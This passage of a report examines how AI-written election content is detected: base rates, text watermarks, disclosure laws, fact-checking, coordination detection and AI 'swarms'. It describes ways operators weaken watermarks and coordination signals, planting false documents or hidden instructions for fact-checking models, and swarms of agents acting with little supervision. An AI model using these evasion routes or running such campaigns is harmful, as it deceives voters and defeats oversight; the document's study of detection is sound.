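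Suppose human and machine posts differ in only one way: 65% of machine posts end with a neat summarising phrase, compared with 35% of human posts. TV is then 0.3, and no detector can score above 0.755 on one post. With 11 posts from each account, about 85% of machine accounts will have the phrase in at least six posts, compared with about 15% of human accounts. TV for the whole set is about 0.70, which raises the limit to about 0.96.

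Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. If the TV between single posts is halved, detection takes roughly four times as many posts.

The results of Trokhymovych and colleagues support this. On the real automated accounts, their best score was 0.72 for single tweets. It rose to 0.99 when they averaged the scores across all of an account's tweets, and 20 tweets per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

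The argument assumes that one source wrote all the posts and that each post adds new evidence. An operator could weaken the signal by writing most of an account's posts by hand and generating the rest. The operator could also give each account only a few posts. Defenders could still judge those posts together, but only if they knew from other evidence which accounts belonged to the operation.

### What a flag means when machine posts are rare

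The chance that a flagged post really is machine-written depends on how common such posts are. If π is the share of posts that machines wrote, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1% of posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are machine-written, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 that people wrote. Only 90 of its 189 flags, about 48%, are right.

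A 1% share of machine-written text is realistic. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated that the share on Reddit's main politics forum peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. That estimate covers only texts of at least 250 tokens, because detection is more reliable on longer text. Chen and colleagues' election classifier flagged 1.37% of 24.7 million tweets, but a false-positive rate of 1.37% could produce that count even if none of the tweets were machine-written.

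If the false-positive rate in the example fell to 0.1%, about 90% of the flags would be right, and at 0.01%, about 99% would be. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon seem to reach 0.01% on long English texts. *Synthetic Sources?* found no errors in 200 human texts, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 0.01% for short political posts, researchers would need to test about 30,000 posts written by people without one false positive.

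### Removing political speech

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a platform that automatically deleted every flagged post among those 24.7 million tweets would have removed about 245,000 tweets written by people in the three months the data cover. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce these wrongful deletions but miss more machine-written tweets.

Dawkins and colleagues also warn that detectors may wrongly flag text by some demographic groups, or by people with different language skills, more often than text by others. They add that a language model can help someone who isn't fluent to write a clear message. A rule against machine-written political posts would therefore also bar posts from voters who used a chatbot to express their own opinions in a second language.

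Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty. But people are poor at recognising machine-written tweets, so a reviewer who only rereads the post will add little. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the account's history and its links to other accounts.

Some general-purpose models can also identify human writers. When shown recent Reddit comments one at a time, without web search, Claude Fable 5.2 named the user who wrote the comment in 31% of cases. A government could therefore take a model meant to detect fake voters and use it to identify real voters who criticise it anonymously.

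Correctly flagging a post as machine-written doesn't show that it is false. The same flag could apply to the Eastmere clerk's reminder, which was true. Many American newspapers also now publish articles written partly or wholly with AI.

Who wrote a post can matter even when nothing in it is false. In astroturfing, an operator creates the appearance of broad public support, and each post may express only an opinion. Dawkins and colleagues explain that the deception lies in the false appearance of a crowd, which fact-checkers can't expose by checking claims. If 300 supposed residents of Eastmere oppose a ballot measure and one model wrote all their posts, that is a good reason to investigate the accounts. It doesn't prove the accounts are fake, because 300 real residents might have asked the same chatbot for help.

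## Do watermarks and disclosure rules make machine-written election content traceable?

A watermark can link a few hundred words of text to the company whose model wrote them, with a small risk of error. It works poorly on short posts, and it helps only if the company marks its text and lets people check for the mark. Disclosure rules can cover companies and campaigns that operate under their own names, but they do little about a foreign operator who uses false names.

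### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical mark that a generator leaves in its text so that someone can recognise the text later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version, which repeats four steps for every word:

1. A program combines the word that the model has just written with a secret key to produce a number.
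2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It makes the green words somewhat more likely.
4. The model picks the next word, and the program makes new lists.

Suppose a model has written "Turnout in Eastmere was" and assigns "high" and "strong" equal probability as the next word. If only "strong" is green and the program multiplies its odds by 7.4, as in one of the team's tests, the model picks it 88% of the time. After a different word, "strong" may be red, so readers don't see the same words repeatedly. When only one continuation makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model picks it whatever its colour, and that word adds almost nothing to the mark.

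Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words, without needing the model. The checker then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words (strictly, tokens), g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. A person who doesn't know the key will use about γT green words by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how far the text lies above what chance would produce.

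With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If 70% of its tokens are green, z is about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a z above 4, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts exceed. It would catch about 96% of 200-token texts that average 70% green tokens.

A 30-token post with the same share of green tokens has a z of 2.2. To exceed 4, it would need at least 26 green tokens, and only about 3% of marked posts would have that many. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 would catch more marked posts, but it would also flag about 2% of human posts of that length. Among the 24.7 million election tweets that Chen and colleagues studied, the lower threshold would produce roughly half a million false alarms, compared with about 740 at a threshold of 4.

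Checkers can detect watermarks in short posts more reliably by testing an account's posts together. Twenty watermarked posts of 30 tokens each would have a combined z-score of about 9.8.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts from a small open-weight model at a z-score threshold of 4. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, often passages the model had memorised. The theoretical false-positive rate depends on some simplifying assumptions, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false alarms than the theory predicts. Repeated phrases can also cause false alarms unless the checker counts each phrase only once.

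False voting details, such as "Polls in Eastmere close at noon on Tuesday," are hard to watermark because they are short and leave the model little choice of words.

### SynthID-Text and the companies that use watermarks

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which instead chooses each word through a tournament between candidates. The key and the last four tokens determine several scores of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. In a three-round example, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. It pairs them and keeps the word with the higher first score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The second and third scores decide the next two rounds, and the model writes the winner. To check a text, a program averages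 the scores of its words, which tend to be higher in marked text.

In its standard form, this method doesn't change how likely the model is to choose each word, averaged over all the random numbers the key can produce. Google tested whether users noticed a difference by comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and found no significant difference. The test measured quality, so it doesn't show how often a checker would recognise Gemini's text after people had posted it online.

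Google DeepMind reports that it watermarks text from the Gemini app and website. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies its watermarks worldwide. The company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before the European rules took effect.

OpenAI began later and more cautiously, announcing on October 5, 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks, using its own method, textGrain. Business customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector did substantially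 worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word an answer.

As a rough guess from OpenAI's figures, its detector would catch only about one in eight social media posts of 30 tokens. This assumes that the detector's signal grows with the square root of the text's length, as z does.

### Who can check, and what the mark misses

The public can't yet check text for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector to selected groups, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI requires researchers and expert organisations to apply for access. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early watermark of this kind in 2022, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). But restricting access makes it harder for an operator to test drafts against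 a detector.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company watermarks its text without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, to see whether the digits influenced the choice, as they would with a watermark. The published version of the test found nothing in ten attempts. A redesigned version found a clear shift in a marked model, Claude Fable 5.1, and none in two presumably unmarked Claude models. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed a shift as large as Fable's. Regulators who want to verify a company's marking will probably need its key or its detector.

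Each company has its own watermark key, so a fact-checker has to consult every company's detector. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, about 3% of human-written texts will get at least one false flag.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. SynthID-Text changes how a program picks words from the model's probabilities, but doesn't change the model. Whoever runs an open-weight model also runs that program, so the text carries a watermark only if that person wants it to. InfoQ (2026) notes that Google has published free code for marking such text, which helps honest users but doesn't require anyone else to use it.

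**Mixed writing** weakens the mark. If a person writes half of the 200-token text in the earlier example, its z falls from 5.7 to 2.8, below the threshold. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when Claude only proofreads a text, its few corrections may carry too little of the mark to detect. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full mark. A voter in Eastmere who writes an honest post in Polish and has Claude translate it would publish marked text, while someone who types a false polling date and has Claude fix the spelling probably would not. The mark is evidence that Claude processed the text, but it doesn't show who had the idea or whether the claim is true.

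### How much AI-made content campaigns publish

Candidates also use these tools, usually without telling voters. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI-made text and images from 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. They collected 29,996 text samples from campaign websites, X and emails, and 104,562 images, nearly all from X. Many candidates had no website or account the team could find, and the text from X came from only 696 candidates.

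For text, the team used version 3 of the commercial detector Pangram and counted both "AI" and "mixed" verdicts as flags. Pangram flagged 7.6% of the samples (8.2% on X, 7.5% on websites and 3.7% in emails). The researchers did not measure its error rate on campaign text. Other tests have found very few false alarms on long English texts, but the samples from X averaged only 125 tokens.

The image results are much less certain. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which flagged 6.1% of the images. They first tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-made, and its answers matched the earlier labels 78.3% of the time. It missed about a third of the AI-made images (16.5% of the whole sample) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of the whole sample).

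In the test, the tool wrongly flagged a tenth of ordinary images. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there, but nobody knows how much lower. If it missed a third of the AI-made campaign images, as it did in the test, their true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9%.

To measure growth, the researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (all AI-made), combining text and images. These are the averages:

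| Race | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| State senate | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| Mayor | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The increase from 2024 to 2025 was statistically significant for the three legislatures, while the increase from 2023 to 2024 was significant only for mayors. The large increase for the US House is based on only six special elections in 2025, with 12 candidates. The state house figures cover far more campaigns and show a smaller increase.

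Challengers used AI most. Incumbents scored about 20% lower, the largest difference that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. Candidates for Congress scored 16% higher than candidates for state legislatures, and Republicans 5% higher than Democrats. The average scores are low, so these are all small differences in the amount of AI content.

Almost nobody disclosed using AI. The team found one campaign website with a notice, which did not specify which content was AI-made. They checked 505 posts on X with images that the tool had flagged and found no labels from the candidates or the platform, though some of those images may have been flagged wrongly and needed no label. Spending reports added little information. In them, 129 candidates reported paying for AI tools, many for scheduling or outreach, and the detectors found AI content from only about half of those candidates.

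The study left out video, which the Wesleyan Media Project tracks in political advertising. By October 2026 the project had identified 220 AI-made ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them did not disclose using AI. The project considers its count almost certainly too low because AI is hard to spot.

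AI-made campaign content is not in itself disinformation. A councillor who has a chatbot draft an accurate page about her record deceives nobody about it. But an ad that showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11" put a real person in an invented scene. The detectors in the campaign study can't tell these cases apart.

### Who has to label what

Three sets of rules now apply to such content in the United States and Europe:

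| Rule | Who must do what | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | AI companies with at least 1 million monthly users must put origin data in generated images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Smaller services and everyone who generates only text |
| EU AI Act, marking | Companies that provide generative AI must make its output, including text, detectable by machines | Operators who run an open-weight model themselves |
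| EU AI Act, disclosure | Professional users must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest | Private individuals, and text that a responsible person has reviewed |
| State laws on deceptive election media | People who distribute the content must label it or, in Texas and Minnesota, not distribute it | Content that isn't deceptive, and in many states anything published well before the election |

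California's law took effect in August 2026. Indicator tested 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* and concluded that their tools need work. Chatbots also mostly failed to recognise generated images after the law took effect.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. A law signed in July postponed other parts of the act but not these, as Zohaib Ahmed (2026) explains in *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI*. The July law gave systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, and that exemption has now ended. The marks have to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves room for argument about short posts. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

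The duty to label published text has a wide exception. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, the duty does not apply when someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text and documented the review. A campaign whose manager checks every draft in this way may therefore publish AI-written policy pages without a label.

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws on AI-generated election content, 24 of them requiring labels. Most of the laws apply only in the 30 to 120 days before a vote. Penalties vary widely. New Mexico can fine an offender $1,000 per violation, while Mississippi allows up to five years in prison. There is no equivalent federal law, although Representative Shontel Brown proposed one in October 2026 for altered audio and video of candidates.

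Courts have struck down some of these rules. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, brought by the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris, a federal judge blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the right to free speech. The law required a label on parody in letters as large as any others in the video, and on this video the label would have filled the screen. Another California law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. The judge struck it down too, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. A law that required a smaller label and covered less content might survive.

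There is little sign that the state laws have changed what campaigns publish. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, adjusting for the election year, and found no overall difference. Federal candidates used slightly less AI under such a law, while state and local candidates showed no clear change. They count AB 2839 as in force from January 2024, although the court had blocked most of it before that November's election, which could hide some of the effect of laws that did apply. Candidates also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since voters in an experiment by Dempsey, cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing an AI label.

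Covert foreign operators have even less reason to comply, because state penalties work only against people whom a prosecutor or wronged candidate can identify and take to court. Marking could still catch an operator who uses a commercial chatbot, but OpenAI's current plan marks text based on the user's location rather than the readers'. An operator in Iran writing for a newspaper in Florida would get unmarked text from ChatGPT by default, unless the service treated the account as European. Claude's mark would be present wherever the operator was, but to find it, the newspaper's editor would have to suspect the article and get access to Anthropic's detector.

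## Can false claims and coordinated accounts be detected, whoever wrote the words?

Researchers can detect many false stories and coordinated campaigns without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Unlike watermarks and labels, these methods don't depend on the author's cooperation. They do worst on stories that are mostly true and on small campaigns that post slowly, and a detector sensitive enough to catch those will also flag many honest people.

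### Checking a claim about a polling date

An automated fact-checker usually works in four steps. It might check this invented post from Eastmere: "The school has flooded, so voting has moved to Thursday. Typical of this council."

1. **Find the checkable claims.** The remark about the council is an opinion. That leaves two claims: the school has flooded, and the voting day has changed.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** The system finds a newspaper report on the flood, the election office's notice for this year's vote, and a similar notice from the last election.
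3. **Compare.** For each document, the system decides whether it supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The newspaper supports the first claim. This year's notice gives Tuesday as the voting day and contradicts the second. The old notice is irrelevant.
4. **Give a verdict.** The flood is real and the new date is false. With no decisive document, the right verdict would be "not enough evidence".

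A language model can help with all four steps. It can recognise a claim phrased in slang, write the search queries and explain the verdict in plain words. It can also condense material for people to judge. *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026) used a model to summarise up to 1,000 tweets about each of 568 rumours from the 2020 and 2022 US elections, and used the summaries to look for recurring themes.

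Mistakes add up across the four steps. If each step were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be correct only about 66% of the time.

Recent events cause some of the worst mistakes. Suppose the clerk moves voting from the flooded school to the library at 7 a.m. on election day, and a resident posts the news before the election office updates its website. The system finds yesterday's notice, which names the school, and marks a true and useful post as false. Local rules are also hard to check, because few documents explain how they apply to one building. For example, whether a flood can extend voting hours depends on state law and sometimes on a judge.

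Archives of earlier fact-checks help only if someone has already checked the claim. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined 135 false, misleading or unconfirmed stories from the 2022 US midterms and found that fact-checkers fell short in all three respects.

However, many new rumours are variations on old ones, so a system can look for the familiar story instead of the exact claim. *UKElectionNarratives* (Haouari, Scarton and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of misleading narratives from recent European elections. It also provides human-labelled examples from the 2019 and 2024 UK general elections and tests how well GPT-4o and other models recognise the narratives in them. A match tells an analyst what kind of story a post belongs to, but doesn't establish that the post is false. A post about missing ballots in Eastmere,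 for example, may fit a well-known false narrative and still be correct.

The evidence a fact-checking system uses can be false. Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which someone plants false documents where the system will search, or hides instructions in the text the model reads. A system that browses the web and uses several tools can carry one error through all its later steps. Research on these weaknesses has grown but remains limited compared with work on misuse and detection. Wei and colleagues want people to review the verdicts, and they want records that outsiders can audit.

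### True facts in a false story

*Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tests how well detectors handle such stories, using 6,798 fake news articles based on 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated, half true and half false. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the articles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those that imitate a published article. A smaller model then revised every article, for example by adding invented authorities or more true facts.

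Two researchers each reviewed the same 480 first drafts, 80 for each strategy, and agreed on 93.5% of them. They flagged 49 drafts. In 31, the model had refused, called its story fictional or corrected the falsehood, and the team filtered such cases out of the whole set. The other 18 contained unverifiable claims.

The table shows the share of articles that the two best models recognised as fake. Both models were set to reason before answering, and the figures are averages over two ways of revising the articles.

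| Strategy | What the article contains | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | An invented story on a given topic | 66% | 91% |
| Expanded falsehood | A story built around a false claim | 88% | 95% |
| Style imitation | A false story modelled on a real article | 62% | 76% |
| Invented context | A true claim in made-up circumstances | 51% | 74% |
| Mismatched context | A true claim with the background of another story | 45% | 65% |
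| Small misstatement | A true claim with minor details changed | 49% | 63% |

Both models did worst when the articles started from true claims. A mismatched story about Eastmere might report, in an account of the vote count, that clerks threw away 200 ballot papers, when the papers were misprints discarded a week before the vote. A fact-checker that looks up only the number will find it correct.

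Older models missed most of these articles. GPT-4o flagged 29% of the expanded falsehoods but only 1% to 2% of the three kinds that distort a true claim. Extra reasoning raised Gemini's score on every strategy, by 3 to 13 points. The paper reports a similar improvement for GPT-5.1, but its detailed results show gains on three strategies and losses on the other three.

Every article in the set is fake, so the test doesn't measure how often a model wrongly flags genuine ones. A detector that always answered "fake" would score 100%. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini may therefore come from Gemini's stronger tendency to call any story fake. The differences between strategies are more informative, since the same model judged all of them.

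Wang and colleagues also looked at the reasons Gemini gave. It mostly cited wrong facts or names when it was right, and relied more on context when it was wrong. Invented authorities made articles easier to detect, probably because they add claims that a model can identify as false. Both models did well on stories about technology, but Gemini was relatively weak on politics and GPT-5.1 on local news.

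Subtle changes were already the hardest to detect in 2023, when Lucas and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether news and posts were false, without training it for the task. On posts from before its training data ended that a model had rewritten, its F1 score was 0.76 when the changes were drastic and 0.60 when they were slight. Its average score was 0.72 on all material from that period and 0.68 on later events. Trained detectors did better on average on the later material, but GPT-3.5 beat them by 0.72 to 0.51 on later articles written by people. That result suggests general knowledge stays useful longer than patterns learned from one set of examples.

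Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Catching Chameleons* that a detector retrained on one generator after another tends to forget what it learned from the earlier ones. They propose leaving the main model unchanged and adding a small trained component for each new generator.

### Judging how a message persuades

FakeSpotter, Spitale and Germani's detector, assesses a text on 19 features without searching for evidence. GPT-4o mini scores each feature three times, and the averages go into a risk formula, with one version for texts of up to 80 words and another for longer texts. The strongest signs of misinformation in short texts were a lack of supporting references, confusion of correlation with cause, and self-contradiction. In longer texts, the strongest sign was emotional language.

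FakeSpotter reached an F1 score of 0.79 on both short and long texts kept out of training. It wrongly flagged 21% of the true short texts and 23% of the true long ones. The short-text rate is based on only 43 texts, 9 of which were flagged, so the real rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

FakeSpotter's error rate of 21% is too high for automatic removal. If 100 of 10,000 posts were false, it would catch about 79 of them but also flag about 2,079 true ones, so only one flag in 27 would be correct. Its scores could still help a person decide what to read first, because 88% of the test texts in the highest risk band were false, compared with 9% in the lowest.

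The method suits rumours too new for any archive, provided they argue or stir up emotion, which a false closing time need not do.

### Finding accounts that act together

Coordination detection looks for accounts that are too similar, so it can expose a campaign even when all its posts are true. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that researchers first connect each account to the things it has shared, such as links or hashtags, and then connect the accounts to each other, with stronger ties between those that have more in common. The method assumes that ordinary users behave somewhat differently from one another.

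One pair of accounts posting at the same times is weak evidence of coordination. Suppose two residents of Eastmere each post 20 times at random moments during the same 12 hours, never twice within the same two-minute slot. They will share about one slot by chance, and the odds of sharing eight or more are about 1 in 600,000. But 10,000 such accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so about 85 innocent pairs would still match that closely. Researchers therefore search for clusters, such as ten accounts that all match one another, because chance would practically never produce 45 matching pairs in one group.

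Real people don't post at random moments, though. They react to the same goal or the same election result, and news outlets cover the same events. Counting matches alone would therefore put large newsrooms at the top of the list. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, correct for this by dividing the number of matching posts by the accounts' output:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Here c is the number of matches between two accounts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts they have written. Two newsrooms with 2,500 posts each and 100 matches score 0.04. Two accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.20, so they look more suspicious despite having fewer matches.

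Some real networks are still easy to find this way. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified coordinated Chinese-language accounts in Japanese-language X because most of their posts used wording that several accounts had posted.

### What survives when a model rewrites every post

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know which accounts are coordinated. They often test detectors on accounts a platform has suspended, which mainly shows whether a detector can find what the platform has already found. Antonakaki and Ioannidis instead inserted their own campaigns into real data.

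They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. To copies of this data they added groups of 5 to 20 invented channels, for which an open-weight model wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed a fictional story. Nothing appeared on Telegram itself. The table gives the AUC of each signal for telling campaign channels from real ones (guessing would score 0.5):

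| Signal | Where it worked | Where it weakened or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts had the same link | Useless when they had none |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when all posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts were spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague rumours |
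| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 for vague rumours at one post a day |

Matching accounts by their text, links or posting times stops working once the operator varies the feature being matched, and a language model makes text easy to reword. Similar meaning is harder to hide because a campaign has to repeat its message. A detector that compares meaning found campaigns written half in Russian and half in English as easily as those in one language.

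The slow campaigns show why a high AUC can mislead. Only about one in twenty of the channels examined belonged to a campaign. The ten channels that the detector ranked most suspicious included one campaign channel on average in the easier of two slow campaigns, and usually none in the harder one.

Account history gives defenders another signal. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts now vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities, and proposes looking for changes in how an account behaves. An account that posted about gardening for six years and switched overnight to ballot fraud deserves a closer look, although genuine users also start posting about politics during elections. Coordinated accounts may also share devices, login addresses or payment details, which are harder to vary, but outsiders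 can seldom see them.

A detector that does well in tests may not do as well in a new election. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that many benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen users, which inflates the scores. It recommends comparing bots with ordinary people who post just as often, and testing detectors on a later election than the one they were trained on.

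### Swarms of AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more capable kind of campaign, which would be run by a "malicious swarm" of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. The agents vary their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, and can work across platforms. Older detectors look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect them to miss these swarms.

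Much of the article is a forecast, in which the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. The evidence so far comes from simulations, where accounts run by language models have been more alike than the forecast suggests.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones on a simulation of X. The campaign agents were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag, but not how to work together. In one version they didn't know who their teammates were, in another they did, and in a third they also discussed strategy and voted on it. Knowing their teammates raised the share of their reposts that went to one another from 82% to 96%, and discussing strategy added little to this increase.

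Their posts were also much more alike, scoring 0.89 to 0.91 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Teamwork can't explain most of this similarity, since agents who didn't know their teammates already scored 0.89. A shared goal is a likelier cause, and the ordinary agents they were compared with were split evenly between two political sides. A swarm that isn't trying to hide might therefore be easy to find, but the simulation doesn't show what a swarm would look like if its operator had told it to avoid detection.

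Detection also depends on how ordinary accounts write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which the same model wrote the posts for 100 ordinary channels, then added campaigns to it. The detector for similar meaning, which had found every such campaign in the real data, scored about 0.6, close to guessing. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the whole network looked coordinated. The campaign channels also published far more cover posts than in the first test, which accounts for part of the drop. If more people let chatbots write their posts, campaigns could become harder to detect on real platforms.

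Schroeder and colleagues want to make manipulation expensive, since they don't think anyone can prevent it entirely. They propose several defences:

- **Continuous monitoring:** platforms scan live activity for unlikely patterns of coordination, and outsiders audit the results.
- **Optional "AI shields":** users can label, hide or rank lower any posts that probably come from a swarm.
- **Stronger proof of identity:** people can verify themselves and still post anonymously.
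- **An "AI Influence Observatory":** a network of universities, charities and international bodies shares evidence and publishes verified incident reports.
- **Less profit:** platforms stop paying for views that a swarm has generated, and governments act against companies that sell manipulation.

The article acknowledges that each has a weakness. Swarms could learn to imitate a real grassroots movement, or file false reports so that the shields hide their opponents. Requiring proof of identity would exclude people without documents, and requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

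### Who can look for campaigns

Platforms are best placed to detect coordinated accounts because they can see devices, logins and deleted accounts. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the activity figures behind a platform's revenue, so platforms may have little reason to look hard for them. Model developers can see what operators ask for, which let OpenAI connect posts and articles that looked unrelated, but they often can't see how far the results spread. Outside researchers see only public behaviour, but they have no revenue to protect and can publish their methods.

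Researchers outside the platforms have less access to social media data than they once did. In late 2019, they could use Twitter's data service to collect tweets about the UK general election as they appeared. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) analysed 11.3 million of these tweets, from almost 1.2 million users. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024.

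Nobody can count the campaigns that researchers would have found with better access to data. Limited access probably also makes them rely on data from old elections. *New Election, Same Old Story* came out in October 2026 but uses tweets from 2020 and 2022. Telegram still lets anyone collect messages from public channels, which made the work of Antonakaki and Ioannidis possible, but it publishes no data on what it removes. Schroeder and colleagues want policymakers to encourage platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy.

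### When lawful groups look like a campaign

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that not all coordination is manipulation. Union members may agree to post at noon, and supporters of a candidate may share the same link within minutes of each other. A government could point to such patterns to dismiss an opposition movement as a network of bots.

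The errors are also uneven across groups of channels. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest slow campaign, the detector in the Telegram study had to flag about 17% of the real channels as well. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The bias depends on the detection method. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the detector for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Channels of any political leaning look coordinated when they relay the same sources.

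Detectors can also flag people who sincerely repeat a campaign's story but aren't part of the operation. In the simulated Telegram, about 15 ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story in their own words after it appeared in their feeds, and the detector flagged most of them.

Supporters of coordination detection reply that it flags accounts for their behaviour rather than their opinions, so no authority has to decide what is true. That answers the worry about censoring particular views, but a protest movement could still be flagged by mistake, because it also behaves in a coordinated way. To guard against this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis want anyone using such a detector to audit its errors for each community and have people review the results. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

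Using different kinds of evidence would also help. If 300 residents of Eastmere paste a letter that a campaign group suggested, their posts will match in text, link and timing. Before acting, a platform can check whether the accounts have separate devices and years of unrelated activity. An outside researcher usually can't, and would do better to publish the pattern without naming the accounts.

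## Can the same models help voters resist election falsehoods?

Reading a short article written by a language model, or talking with one, makes people slightly less likely to believe election rumours, and the effect can last at least a week. Conversations can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories within days of a shooting, when investigators have released few facts. Chatbots are less reliable when voters ask how to vote, and many people who believe a rumour may never ask a chatbot about it.

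### How prebunking works

Debunking corrects a falsehood after people have encountered it. People often still rely on the falsehood after reading the correction, so some researchers prefer prebunking, which means warning people beforehand. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Someone who is shown a weak version of a false argument, along with the reasons it is wrong, should be better prepared for the full version.

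Before an election, the clerk in Eastmere might write: "You may hear that we counted a box of ballots twice. Every box has a numbered seal, and two people sign for it before and after the count, so a second count would show in the records." A prebunk can also explain a technique, such as quoting invented experts, instead of rebutting a particular claim.

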